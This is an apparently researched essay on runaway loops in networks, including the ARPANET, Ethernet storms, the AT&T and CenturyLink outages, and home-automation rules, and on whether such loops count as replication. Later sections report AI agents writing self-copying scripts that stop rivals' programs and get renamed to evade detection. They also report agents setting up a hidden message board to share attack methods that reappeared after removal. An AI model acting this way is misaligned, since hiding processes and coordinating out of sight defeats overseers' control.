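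This work had priority over users' traffic and used most of the nodes' processor time and memory. The nodes no longer had room for the short test messages that neighbours exchanged to check a line, so they marked working lines as dead. A line returning to service carried routing updates for a minute before it carried any data, which probably helped the loop continue while users had no connection.

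### How one update became three

The three updates were identical except for their numbers. In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000, so each number is the previous one with a single 1 turned into a 0. Node 29, a neighbour of node 50, had a hardware fault that made it lose bits in this way. Rosen thinks that node 50 wrote only number 44, and that one of the two faulty nodes corrupted it twice.

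Each update carried a checksum, a value calculated from its contents and used to detect errors introduced in transit. But a node that resent an update rebuilt it from its tables, which had no such protection, so the wrong number went out in a packet that passed the check. Protecting the tables would have used scarce memory or processor time, and the designers had not thought it worthwhile for a problem that might occur once a year.

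Nobody saw the bits change, so this explanation is an inference. The engineers first suspected that node 50's clock was running 10 to 100 times too fast, but that would not explain why the updates were otherwise identical. The original update could also have been number 8, with two bits added, but lost bits were a much more common fault.

The accident was also more likely than it might seem. The highest of the six bits is worth 32, half of 64. Under this rule, if a number loses that bit and any other bit, one after the other, the three versions always form a circle.

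### Why restarting single nodes did not help

The engineers first restarted the nodes in their own building, which cleared the nodes' tables. These nodes worked well until the engineers reconnected them to the network and their neighbours sent them the three updates again. Restarting every node at the same time would have ended the loop immediately, because no node would have had a copy left to send.

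The engineers instead changed the software on every node to ignore updates from node 50, which was harmless because node 50 was out of service anyway. They found this fix within an hour but needed several more hours to apply it. Most nodes had no staff on site, and the control centre could reach them only through the network that had failed.

The limit of 12 updates a minute did not slow the loop, because it applied to writing updates and not to copying them. To prevent a repeat, the engineers replaced "≤ 32" in the rule with "< 32". A node that holds 8 then no longer accepts 40. Since 8 still replaces 44 and 44 still replaces 40, the whole network would settle on 8. Two lost bits can no longer create a circle of three, but other circles remain possible. For example, 21 counts as later than 0, 42 as later than 21, and 0 as later than 42. Rosen warned that related problems could occur. He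 wanted an alarm that would detect when one process was using too much of a node's capacity and put the node into a state from which the control centre could restart it.

Amazon's storage service S3 had a similar weakness when it failed on 20 July 2008. Its servers shared information about the state of the system by gossip, a method in which each server passes its information to others. According to Amazon's explanation, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, a handful of messages had a single wrong bit that left them readable but incorrect. A reader of Slashdot (2008) quoted another part, in which Amazon admitted that it used checksums for customers' files but not for this internal information. A false message can spread by gossip without a circle of sequence numbers, because each server that accepts it passes it on.

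### Broadcast storms on Ethernet

Ethernet, the usual technology for wired local networks, can produce endless copies even when no data is corrupted. Devices called switches forward its packets, which are called frames. A switch records which port each computer's frames arrive through, and sends frames for that computer out through the same port. If it has no port recorded for the destination, or if the frame is a broadcast for everyone, it sends copies through every port except the one the frame came in by.

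Suppose someone connects switches A, B and C in a triangle, and a computer attached to A sends a broadcast.

1. A sends one copy to B and one to C.
2. B passes its copy to C, and C passes its copy to B.
3. Both copies return to A, which sends each of them round again.

Two copies now travel round the triangle in opposite directions, and R is 1 for each. On every lap, the switches also deliver both copies to every computer on the network. With more links, the copies multiply. In an example with four interconnected switches from the University of Houston's *Loops in Ethernet Topologies*, three copies become seven and then 14, so R is about 2.

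Ethernet frames have no lifetime limit. According to the Technical University of Sofia's *MAC Database Instability*, they circulate until something breaks the loop. Copies of frames from one computer keep arriving through different ports, so each switch keeps changing its record of where that computer is and may send ordinary frames the wrong way.

In *An Algorithm for Distributed Computation of a Spanning Tree*, Perlman (1985) wanted to prevent people from bringing down a network "merely by plugging a cable into the wrong place". Her spanning-tree protocol allows loops in the wiring, because they provide spare routes if a link fails, but makes the switches block enough links to leave only one path between any two points.

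1. Every switch has a unique ID and starts by claiming to be the root of the network, in short HELLO messages to its neighbours.
2. A switch that hears of a root with a lower ID gives up its claim, so the switch with the lowest ID becomes the root.
3. Each of the others works out its distance from the root and keeps its shortest route open.
4. Where several switches could carry traffic to the same part of the network, the one nearest the root does so. The others keep their links to that part in reserve and ignore data from them, but continue to listen for HELLO messages.

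In the triangle, if A is the root, B and C keep their links to A, and the link between B and C carries no data. The root sends HELLO messages at regular intervals. If they stop arriving, the switches calculate a new tree and may open a reserve link. They wait before opening it because a loop does far more damage than a short interruption. *Transparent Interconnection of Lots of Links (TRILL)* (Touch and Perlman, 2009) gives the delay in the original version of the protocol as up to 30 seconds.

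### Four days without a network at Beth Israel Deaconess

The network at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used this protocol but still failed repeatedly over four days in November 2002. According to Berinato's *All Systems Down*, a researcher's file-sharing program sent several gigabytes of data across the network on Wednesday 13 November. A Boston Globe article reports that he stopped the program when the hospital phoned him, but the trouble continued.

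Engineers began turning off switches to find the source. This forced the remaining switches to recalculate the tree, which took so much processor time that they stopped forwarding traffic. That evening the engineers found a loop and removed spare links, but the network slowed again the next morning.

The network was too large for the protocol's settings. Each switch that passes on a HELLO message increases the message's age, and switches discard messages that are too old. With the standard settings, no two switches should be more than seven hops apart. Some were ten hops from the root, as John Halamka, the hospital's chief information officer, explained in an email reproduced in *News Article "Beth Israel Deaconess copes with a massive computer crash"* (shyam, 2002). A switch that far away could lose track of the root and open a link that should have stayed closed. The seven-hop limit applies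 only to the protocol's own messages, although Berinato writes that data lost its way after seven hops.

Circulating frames alone may not have kept the network down. The network settled at about six on Wednesday evening, when most staff went home, but the engineers did not remove the spare links until after nine. Frames in a closed loop would have kept circulating through the night. More likely, heavy traffic made switches lose HELLO messages and open the wrong links, and the resulting temporary loops added to the traffic. Touch and Perlman confirm that losing enough of these messages can cause temporary loops. In his later account, Geek Doctor's *caregroup network outage* (2008), Halamka adds that configuration changes he approved during the outage made the flood worse.

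On Friday, the hospital shut down the network and switched to paper. The image archive was one of the most distant parts of the network, and the engineers separated it from the rest with a router, which does not depend on the spanning tree. They then built a new core, and the network was working normally by noon on Monday. Halamka reports that no patients were harmed, but some laboratory results took five hours instead of 45 minutes. Berinato cites state records showing that the emergency room closed for four hours on Thursday, but Kilbridge (2003) says in *Computer Crash* that it stayed open.

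### The AT&T failure of 1990

On 15 January 1990, telephone switches in AT&T's long-distance network across the United States kept knocking each other out of service for nine hours. The network had 114 switches, all running the same new software. Kemp (1990) posted the company's technical report on the sequence of events online in *AT&T Crash Statement*.

1. At about 2:30 p.m., a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It told its neighbours to send no new calls and spent four to six seconds recovering.
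2. It then began to send calls again. The first call told each neighbour that the New York switch was back, and the neighbour began to update its records.
3. For several seconds during this update, a bug left the neighbour vulnerable. If two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data, and the processor that handled these messages had to restart.
4. A backup processor took over, but another such pair of calls could disable it too. The neighbour was then out of service itself, and when it recovered, its first calls could do the same to other switches.

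The triggers were ordinary calls, although popular accounts often blame a special recovery message. The previous software used a separate message to signal that a switch had recovered, and neighbours double-checked that it was working again. In a magazine interview reproduced in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990), Larry Seese of AT&T said the new method was meant to help switches react more quickly.

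*Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reports that about half of the long-distance, international and toll-free calls on AT&T's network failed. *All Circuits are Busy Now* puts the total at more than 50 million blocked calls and traces the failure to a bug, a misplaced "break" command. The failure happened on a public holiday, when there were fewer calls than on a normal Monday.

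Here, R is the average number of switches that one recovering switch knocks out. It depends strongly on the number of calls. Suppose calls reach a neighbour at random, at an average of c per second, and the vulnerable period lasts T seconds. The expected number of pairs that arrive close enough together is about

0.01 × c² × T.

If T is 4, this gives 0.64 dangerous pairs at four calls a second and 0.16 at two. Halving the traffic cuts the number of dangerous pairs by three quarters. The real effect was probably stronger, because disabling both processors took two pairs, one for each.

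The way the network recovered is consistent with this explanation. When standard repairs failed, the engineers suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the processors. The switches could then recover without disabling one another, and the network was stable by 11:30 p.m. AT&T went back to the old software the next day and later reproduced the fault in a laboratory, so this explanation is better supported than Rosen's account of the lost bits.

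### What the networks passed on

On 27 December 2018, a faulty module in the fibre network of CenturyLink, a US telecoms company, produced four malformed packets. According to a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) report quoted in Slashdot's *How Malformed Packets Caused CenturyLink's 37-Hour, Nationwide Outage*, the packets had a valid checksum, a broadcast address and no expiration time. Each node sent them to all its neighbours, including the one they had come from, so the failure resembled a nationwide broadcast storm. The outage lasted almost 37 hours and affected up to 22 million customers, and at least 886 emergency calls did not get through, according to FCC figures cited by Telecompetitor.

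CenturyLink told Light Reading that the packets kept circulating after engineers had removed the faulty card. As on the ARPANET, the flood also made the network hard to repair remotely. The Register (2019) reports that the nodes were too busy to be reached.

| Failure | What passed from node to node | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | A stored update, probably one original and two altered versions | Ignoring all updates from node 50 |
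| Ethernet storm | Identical frames | Blocking or unplugging a link |
| CenturyLink, 2018 | Identical packets | Filters, and removing spare routes |
| AT&T, 1990 | A temporary fault, with no message copied | Reducing the number of call messages |

On the ARPANET, a node that received an altered number stored it and passed it on, so the updates may count as replicators. Switches in a broadcast storm copy a frame without reading or changing its contents. At AT&T, each switch sent its own new calls and already had the bug, so only the outage spread from switch to switch.

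### Hop limits and ageing

These differences determine which safeguards can work. Internet packets have a hop limit that stops them from going back and forth between two routers forever. LibreTexts' *Routing Loops* calls this limit "Time to Live". A similar field in CenturyLink's packets would eventually have ended every chain of copies.

A hop limit, like Lambda's limit on repeated runs, does not cap the total number of copies. If every node turns one packet into two, a limit of ten hops allows about 2,000 copies and a limit of 30 allows about 2.1 billion. The limit therefore has to be low on networks that copy packets in several directions.

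Perlman later helped design a way to add a hop count to Ethernet traffic, which she describes in *RBridge Protocol*. Switches wrap each frame in an extra header containing the count, so a temporary loop does much less damage. *Exact Hop Count* proposes a stricter check, in which each node compares a packet's count with the number of hops remaining to the destination and discards the packet if they differ. A stray packet would then usually be discarded before it circled the loop many times.

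If nodes store messages and rebuild them, as on the ARPANET, they must also store the limit, or each rebuilt copy will start with a new one. For example, the age in a HELLO message keeps increasing while a switch holds the information in memory, and the switch includes the accumulated age when it passes the information on. If ARPANET updates had carried such an age and expired after five minutes, the loop would have ended within about that time, because node 50 was not sending anything new.

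ARPANET nodes had a timer that let them accept any update from a source, whatever its number, if they had received no later update from that source for a minute. This helped nodes that had lost contact catch up. The timer did not remove old updates, and in the loop it never ran out because an update with a later number always arrived well within the minute.

An age limit can also be too short, as happened with Beth Israel's distant switches. Neither kind of limit would have stopped the AT&T failure, because no old message was circulating. It would have been better there for a recovering switch to resume its calls gradually, so that two of its calls rarely reached a neighbour within a hundredth of a second.

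## How close these loops come to replication

The routing updates that disabled the ARPANET in 1980 resembled living things in that nodes copied them, including versions that hardware faults had changed. Other software loops copy a message or a program without changing it, and some copy nothing. Biologists and philosophers define replication in several ways, so whether any of these loops replicates depends on the definition.

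### What counts as replication

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" as a general term for genes and anything that behaves like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his broadest definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins lists three qualities of a successful replicator: longevity, fecundity (the number of copies) and copying-fidelity (their accuracy). He considers the lifespan of any single copy relatively unimportant. A tune, for example, can last for centuries even though every songbook that contains it wears out.

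These qualities describe how well something replicates, but not whether the copies can evolve. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for evolution. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. The conditions don't require any particular mechanism of inheritance, so messages as well as animals could in principle meet them.

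Something can do well on one list and badly on the other. If every copy is perfect, there are no differences to select, but evolution can occur even when copying is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which parents of size 0.75 have three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and parents of size 1 have four with an average of 0.9. If the two kinds of parent are equally common, the average size rises from 0.875 to about 0.879 in one generation, even though none of the smaller parents' offspring is the same size as its parent.

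The number of forms that can be inherited also matters. *A New Replicator* (Zachar and Szathmáry, 2010) quotes a distinction that Szathmáry had drawn earlier with John Maynard Smith between limited heredity, in which there are fewer possible forms than individuals, and unlimited heredity, in which there are vastly more. Selection among a few forms soon ends because the best one takes over. In a comment published with *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system*, a reviewer argues that only unlimited heredity makes Darwinian evolution possible. This seems too strict, since two forms are enough to meet Lewontin's conditions, but evolution that keeps producing new forms does need unlimited heredity.

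### Why a fire does not replicate

A fire sustains itself and grows because the heat from one burning branch ignites others. Its R can be well above 1. But a fire does not pass on its character, because the fuel and the air determine what each flame is like. Lightning and a dropped match start the same kind of fire in the same dry wood. If someone sprinkles copper salts on a burning log, its flame turns green, but the next log it ignites burns yellow.

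The copper salts example suggests a test for software loops, which is to change one message or program in the loop and see whether the change appears in the ones it causes. If it doesn't, the loop resembles a fire in that it keeps going without passing on the change.

Zachar and Szathmáry use the word "replicator" more broadly. They include simple molecules that help to produce more of themselves, but call these non-informational replicators to distinguish them from informational ones, which can pass on changes. They also require replicators to multiply. If each turn of a cycle leaves only one thing able to continue it, the cycle merely replaces that thing. By this standard, two autoresponders that exchange absence notices do not multiply anything, but three faulty autoresponders on a mailing list do.

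### Who does the copying

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another like itself. His machine contains a description of itself. It follows the description to build a new machine, and it copies the description, without interpreting it, into the new machine. If someone changes the description, the next machine has the changed design and can pass it on.

Many software loops either carry out instructions or copy them, but not both. When a startup file makes each new shell start another, every shell carries out the instructions in the file, but none copies the file. If a fault changes something in one running shell, the next shell still reads the original file. The hook that kept launching Claude Code worked the same way. In a broadcast storm, by contrast, switches copy a frame without carrying out any instructions in it.

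Von Neumann's machine also builds its own copies. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that its constructor is part of the replicator. But genes need complicated molecular machinery to copy them, much as a page needs a photocopier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls chromosomes and viruses "scaffolded" reproducers because something else reproduces them.

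Genes need outside machinery to copy them, so needing outside help cannot rule out replication. But if outside help is always acceptable, every photocopied page is a replicator. A more useful test is whether a thing's structure affects how often it is copied. Dawkins calls replicators that pass this test "active".

### Loops that pass on a state or an event

The table applies these criteria to five loops.

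| Loop | What recurs | Does a change carry over? | Does the change affect further copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry cascade | An overloaded state | No | No |
| Email loop | A new automatic reply | Only in repeated or quoted text | Rarely |
| Broadcast storm | The same frame | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |
| Fork bomb | A running program | It could, but changes are rare | Usually only by making a copy fail |
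| ARPANET updates | A stored update | Yes | Yes, among a few versions |

Of these loops, a retry cascade is the most like a fire. The overload persists, but it looks the same whether a surge in demand or a brief power cut started it. The AT&T failure of 1990 was similar, in that only the outage spread. A client that retries a request sends it again from its own memory, so if the network garbles one attempt, the next is still correct. Every attempt is therefore a copy of the same original, whereas the philosopher Kim Sterelny and two colleagues require replication to involve copies that are themselves copied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

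An autoresponder normally takes the text of its reply from its owner's settings, so it doesn't copy each notice from the last one. Subject lines and quoted text are exceptions. If each reply repeats the subject line of the first message, a typo in that line stays in the loop, though it usually doesn't affect whether the next program replies. When each bounce contains the previous one, the old text accumulates.

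In the loop between a lead engineer's forwarding rule and a colleague's autoresponder, certain words in the subject line triggered the rule. A notice without those words would have ended the loop, so they presumably affected their own copying. But there were no competing versions.

The two booksellers' programs passed on differences in price exactly. If the fly book had started at a price 10% higher, every later price would also have been 10% higher. But the number of prices never grew beyond one pair, because each new price replaced an old one.

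Conversations between language-model agents are harder to classify. A model's reply depends on the message it answers, so a theme can pass from one message to the next, as when Claudius repeated much of what Seymour Cash had written. Dawkins had a similar problem with memes, his word for ideas, tunes and other units of culture that people copy from each other. He admitted he was on "shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied, because people change an idea when they pass it on.

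Whether one message counts as a copy of another also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Two messages about eternal transcendence have the same topic but different wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a claim about replication becomes arbitrary without a principled way to choose that level. Since both of Anthropic's agents ran on the same model, they might also have reached the same topic without copying it from each other.

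### Faithful copies that never vary

Broadcast storms and fork bombs score well on Dawkins's three qualities. In a broadcast storm, a frame can circulate for hours in many accurate copies. But Ethernet switches normally discard damaged frames, which removes nearly all the differences selection could act on.

A fork bomb comes closer to replication because each new process receives a copy of its parent's memory. If a fault changed a value in one process's memory, the processes later descended from it would inherit the change, so a mechanism for heredity exists.

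Selection could also occur once the process table is full and an administrator begins to kill copies, because a version that tried to fork more often would take more of the freed slots. But variation is missing. Most accidental changes would have no effect or crash the program, and the table fills after a few rounds of forking. Even if one copy in a million had a useful change, there would be a 97% chance that none of the first 32,768 did.

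A fork bomb is therefore a replicator in the sense that it makes faithful copies of itself, but in practice it does not evolve.

### Whether the ARPANET updates were replicators

The ARPANET updates come closest to meeting all of Lewontin's conditions. Errors probably turned one update into three versions, numbered 8, 40 and 44. Nodes passed on each number unchanged, and the number affected whether the next node accepted and copied the update.

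This was real selection, because not every corrupted version could have spread. If a faulty node had dropped a different bit and turned 44 into 12, every node that held 44 would have rejected the new version. Number 40 survived only because nodes replaced 44 with 8, and then 8 with 40.

The nodes did all the copying, which could be an objection to calling this replication, but an enzyme also did all the copying in an experiment that Lewontin cites as clear evidence of natural selection among molecules. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, with an enzyme that copies RNA. When they added a single RNA molecule, the enzyme made many copies, and occasional errors produced new versions. Some of these were copied faster than the original and took over.

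One version of the RNA resisted a substance that slowed copying, doubling every 2.0 minutes in its presence, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original. If the two had started in equal numbers and kept growing at these rates, the resistant version would have outnumbered the original by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. The RNA evolved even though the enzyme did the copying and the mixture contained no instructions for making the enzyme. Accepting the RNA as a replicator but rejecting the updates because nodes copied them would therefore be inconsistent.

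A better objection is that few versions were possible. A six-bit sequence number has only 64 values, whereas an RNA molecule of just ten units has more than a million possible sequences. Errors elsewhere in an update, such as in the delay on a line, would presumably have spread too, but they would not have affected whether nodes accepted the update.

The three versions also could not lead to anything better, because none had a lasting advantage over the other two. Lewontin notes that when selection has brought a population into balance, parents' reproductive success no longer predicts that of their offspring. The numbers in the nodes' memory showed no sign of further change.

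The updates are best described as replicators with very limited heredity. Their copies could differ, and the differences affected which copies spread. In practice, a fork bomb's copies don't vary in this way. A definition of "replicator" that requires unlimited heredity would exclude the updates, but it would also exclude many of the simple molecules that biologists discuss as early replicators.

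### Scripts that agents wrote to copy themselves

In Anthropic's experiment with three incompatible migrations, some agents wrote malicious scripts that copied themselves. Such a script comes close to von Neumann's scheme because it contains its own instructions, copies them and has the computer carry them out. It relies on the server for the machinery to do this, as a virus relies on a cell.

The agents planned the copying, though no person asked for it. They wrote the self-copying scripts to protect their own work. On the ARPANET, no person or program had such a purpose.

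The scripts are evidence that agents may create replicators when they have a use for them, which is a serious concern for anyone who gives agents wide permissions. But the same scripts would be worms if a person had written them for the same purpose, so they are not evidence that copying arises by itself when programs interact.

The scripts probably did not evolve either. One agent running on Opus 4.8 had a script that stopped its rivals' programs, and it planned to give the script a new random name at each deployment to make it harder to find and stop. The copies would then have different names, but none would inherit its name from an earlier copy. Anthropic does not report that copies changed by accident or that better copies displaced worse ones. The scripts seem to have become more aggressive because agents rewrote the code.

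### Copying that began in random code

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) showed that programs can begin to copy themselves even when no person or agent wrote them to do so.

1. A computer created 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible bytes were commands, including two that copied a byte from one place to another. Nearly all the others did nothing.
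2. It joined two randomly chosen programs end to end and ran them as one. The combined program could overwrite any part of itself, including its own commands.
3. It separated the two halves, put them back with the others and repeated the process with new pairs.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, although nobody scored the programs or chose which to keep. These self-copying programs were rarely present at the start. In runs that lasted 128 rounds, a takeover occurred in only 3 of 1,000, compared with 22% when the researchers added one handwritten self-copying program at the start.

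The researchers concluded that the replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, casts doubt on this. It introduces a test that detects a self-copying program before it has spread. The test runs a program next to random bytes, uses whatever replaces those bytes as the next parent, and repeats this five times. The program passes if several separate lines of descent still largely match at the end.

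With this test, they compared programs that interacted with programs that a computer simply generated at random.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them commands | 450,000 |

Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, but a replicator cannot spread without it, because a program on its own has nothing to overwrite. In another test, Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions in which programs combined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared but did not take over.

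Deployed software lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. The programs in the experiment could overwrite one another's code, but an operating system normally stops one process from writing to another's memory. Autoresponders and Wikipedia bots also treat what they receive as data, so an autoresponder reads an email's sender and subject but does not run the message as a program.

Random changes were also much less harmful in the experiment. Most bytes had no effect, so a damaged program still did something, while a random change to ordinary software is more likely to make it crash. The researchers got self-copying programs even with the instructions of the Z80, a real processor, but they had arranged the memory so that programs could not cause an error by writing outside it.

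The shortest possible replicator must also be short enough to arise by chance. In one language that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested, a single byte could copy itself, and self-copying programs took over in almost all runs within 1,000 rounds. In another, SUBLEQ, the shortest self-copying program they could write was 60 bytes long. No self-copying program arose in billions of executions, or in a variant of SUBLEQ where one could be as short as 25 bytes. A program that had to find another server, gain access to it and install itself there would probably need to be much longer.

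Language-model agents meet more of these conditions than ordinary bots do. A model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, and it can usually interpret text that contains mistakes. Agents can also write to files that other agents read. A passage that led each agent to pass it on could therefore spread and change. However, agents running on the same model may also produce similar text without copying one another.

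### Whether removal favours persistent groups

Selection could also act on whole groups of agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that any process that removes groups of misbehaving agents will favour the groups with the most persistent goals. In his example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation set up a hidden message board, where they shared ways to attack another company's systems. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

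The first part of the argument does not require groups to reproduce. Suppose half of 100 groups have a 90% chance of surviving each round of removal and the other half have a 50% chance. After three rounds, about 36 of the more persistent groups and 6 of the others are left. Selection by survival alone has raised the persistent share from 50% to about 85%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the main limitation of this kind of selection, which is that the population shrinks towards zero if nothing replaces the members that disappear.

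For groups to become steadily more persistent, new groups would have to inherit the qualities that helped earlier ones survive. The return of the message board does not show this. An agent may have kept a record of the old board and used it to make the new one, which would be a form of copying. But agents with the same model, task and obstacles may also have come up with the idea again independently.

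Anthropic's experiments show how easily agents can produce the same thing without copying each other. Besides the 18 agents that chose the same branch name, several agents in separate runs of a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. A message board is a much less specific idea than that title, so it can certainly recur without copying too.

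Some philosophers would accept the board's return as enough. Veigl, Suarez and Stencel have proposed the term "reconstitutor" for a structure that reappears in each generation, whatever the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it would be hard to predict how such structures evolve without knowing what one generation passes to the next. This objection applies here because, if the agents reinvented the board, deleting their records of it would not prevent another, but changing the task might.

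An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could give two groups of agents message boards with different arbitrary features, such as file-naming schemes, and then clear both boards. If each group's new board tended to have the features of its old one, something must have carried them over. Groups that had never seen a board would show how often agents invent one anyway. The existing case is a single board that came back once, so it allows neither comparison. OpenAI also cleared that board without knowing it was there, so there is no sign that its particular features helped it return.

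Anderson also argues that groups with more persistent goals will tend to be more ambitious. This is less convincing, because a group with modest aims might attract less attention and so survive longer. He acknowledges that the incident is mixed evidence for his wider claim about ambition, since the agents never tried to do more than get the answers to their evaluation.

Anderson also describes how real heredity could arise. Accounts of the incident will almost certainly enter later models' training data, and some OpenAI models interacted with the group during their own training. This could make later models more likely to form similar groups, even if no agent kept a record of the board. He doesn't expect a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could reinforce the tendency from one generation of models to the next.

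## What the cases can show about interacting agents

Loops between programs bear on three broader claims about interacting agents: that parts can each work as specified and still fail together, that people can foresee such failures, and, most boldly, that the behaviour of simple bots predicts that of language-model agents.

### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four failures combined there in a way nobody had foreseen. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

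Perrow thought such accidents were rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system can interact in ways people do not expect or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

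Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on failures, whereas accidents can also happen when parts that have not failed interact unsafely. Two echo servers that return the same packet to each other are a very simple example, so a loop requires neither a failed part nor complexity. Coupling matters more for the harm a loop does. The programs that priced the fly book acted once a day, which left people weeks to notice the problem, while the trading programs in the flash crash acted within seconds.

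Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic. Perrow argued that safety measures make a system more complex and so cause further accidents, but the only measure he considered was redundancy, such as backup devices. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

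Software loops offer some support to both sides. In the AWS outage of October 2025, automatic health checks removed capacity from a service that was already having problems. But keeping a record of past replies makes an autoresponder far less likely to loop, while making it only slightly more complicated.

### A telephone call that never arrives

Telephone engineers have long known that parts that work separately can fail when combined. In the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let engineers add features such as call forwarding, and these features affected one another. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives the example of an office worker, Alice, who signs up for a service that forwards calls to wherever she is.

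1. Someone calls Alice's office number, which forwards every call to the mobility service.
2. The service looks up Alice's location and finds that she is in her office.
3. The service forwards the call to her office number, which forwards it to the service again.

Both features follow their specifications. An engineer who tested them while Alice was at home would find nothing wrong, because the loop occurs only when she is at her desk. Preventing the loop requires an exception on the office number for calls from the service, but nobody designing call forwarding alone would think to add one.

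The same combination of features can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, they should stop at Bob's phone. The settings are identical in both cases, so the features' specifications are not enough to determine which outcome is a failure. That depends on how the whole system should behave, which often nobody has decided.

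### When a group of agents becomes unstable

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to AI agents. It treats a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities whose next values depend on their current ones. These might be prices, or the agents' strategies if the agents learn. Such a system may settle down, amplify a disturbance, or cycle. It can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes.

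A small change in conditions can also cause an abrupt change in behaviour, called a phase transition. The booksellers' pricing loop, for example, switches from shrinking prices to runaway growth when the product of the two factors passes 1.

Learning adds another source of instability because each agent changes the conditions under which the others learn. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards. A single agent using it will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several agents may cycle between strategies and never settle.

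Most of this research used small, abstract games and simple learning programs. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems of early 2025. In 2023, Fort ran one of the few tests with large models, connecting GPT-4(V), which can interpret images, with the image generator DALL-E 3. Their outputs were stable or unstable depending on the starting input.

The echo servers and the telephone features show that parts that work individually can fail when combined, but not how often this happens or whether anyone could have predicted it.

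### Checking home-automation rules

Home automation is a good place to look for loops before they happen because its rules are short and explicit. Each rule has a trigger, an action and sometimes a condition. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes one rule that turns the lights on when the light level falls below 30 lux and another that turns them off when it rises above 50 lux.

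Let d be the daylight that reaches the sensor and L the light that the lamps add. The two rules keep triggering each other if

d < 30 and d + L > 50.

If the lamps add 40 lux, the lights keep turning on and off whenever daylight is between 10 and 30 lux. If the lamps add 20 lux or less, no loop is possible. The same two rules could therefore work well in one room and fail every evening in another. Chi and colleagues warn that the flickering could damage the lamps or cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

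Chi and colleagues built HomeGuard, a program that checks for unwanted interactions among apps whenever a user installs one on Samsung's SmartThings platform. HomeGuard extracts the new app's rules by symbolic execution, which means following the possible paths through the code with symbols in place of actual values, and compares them with the rules of the apps already installed. It reports a loop if two rules' actions can trigger each other, both rules' conditions can hold at once, and the actions contradict each other. The user then decides what to do. Chi and colleagues found many unwanted interactions of several kinds among apps in SmartThings' public collection.

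A loop may have more than two members, so checking pairs of rules can miss it. Kantor (1996), in *Is Concurrent Call Forwarding Possible?*, recalls a telephone switch at the University of California, San Diego, that could handle two extensions forwarding calls to each other. But when three extensions forwarded calls in a ring and someone called one of them, the whole switch stopped responding. A checker can find rings of any length by searching for closed paths, as the scanner for agent projects does.

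People can't be expected to check every pair of rules in their heads, since ten rules form 45 pairs and 50 rules form 1,225. According to *TAPInspector* (2021), most users may not realise that their apps interact, because different developers write them independently.

Automatic checks can also fail. *SHACR* (2026) presents a checker that uses a language model to interpret the rules in buildings that combine several platforms. The checker can make mistakes if a rule's description does not match what the device does. The model may also give a plausible answer that contradicts the checker's record of the rules.

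### Why no checker can catch every loop

Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

1. Suppose a checker H always gives the right answer.
2. A programmer writes a program D, which reads the text of any program and asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
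3. The programmer gives D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H answers that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

The result also applies to loops between bots. Suppose bot A runs a program P whenever a message arrives and replies once P has finished, and bot B answers every reply. Once started, the exchange continues indefinitely if and only if P stops each time it runs. A checker that could predict every loop could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

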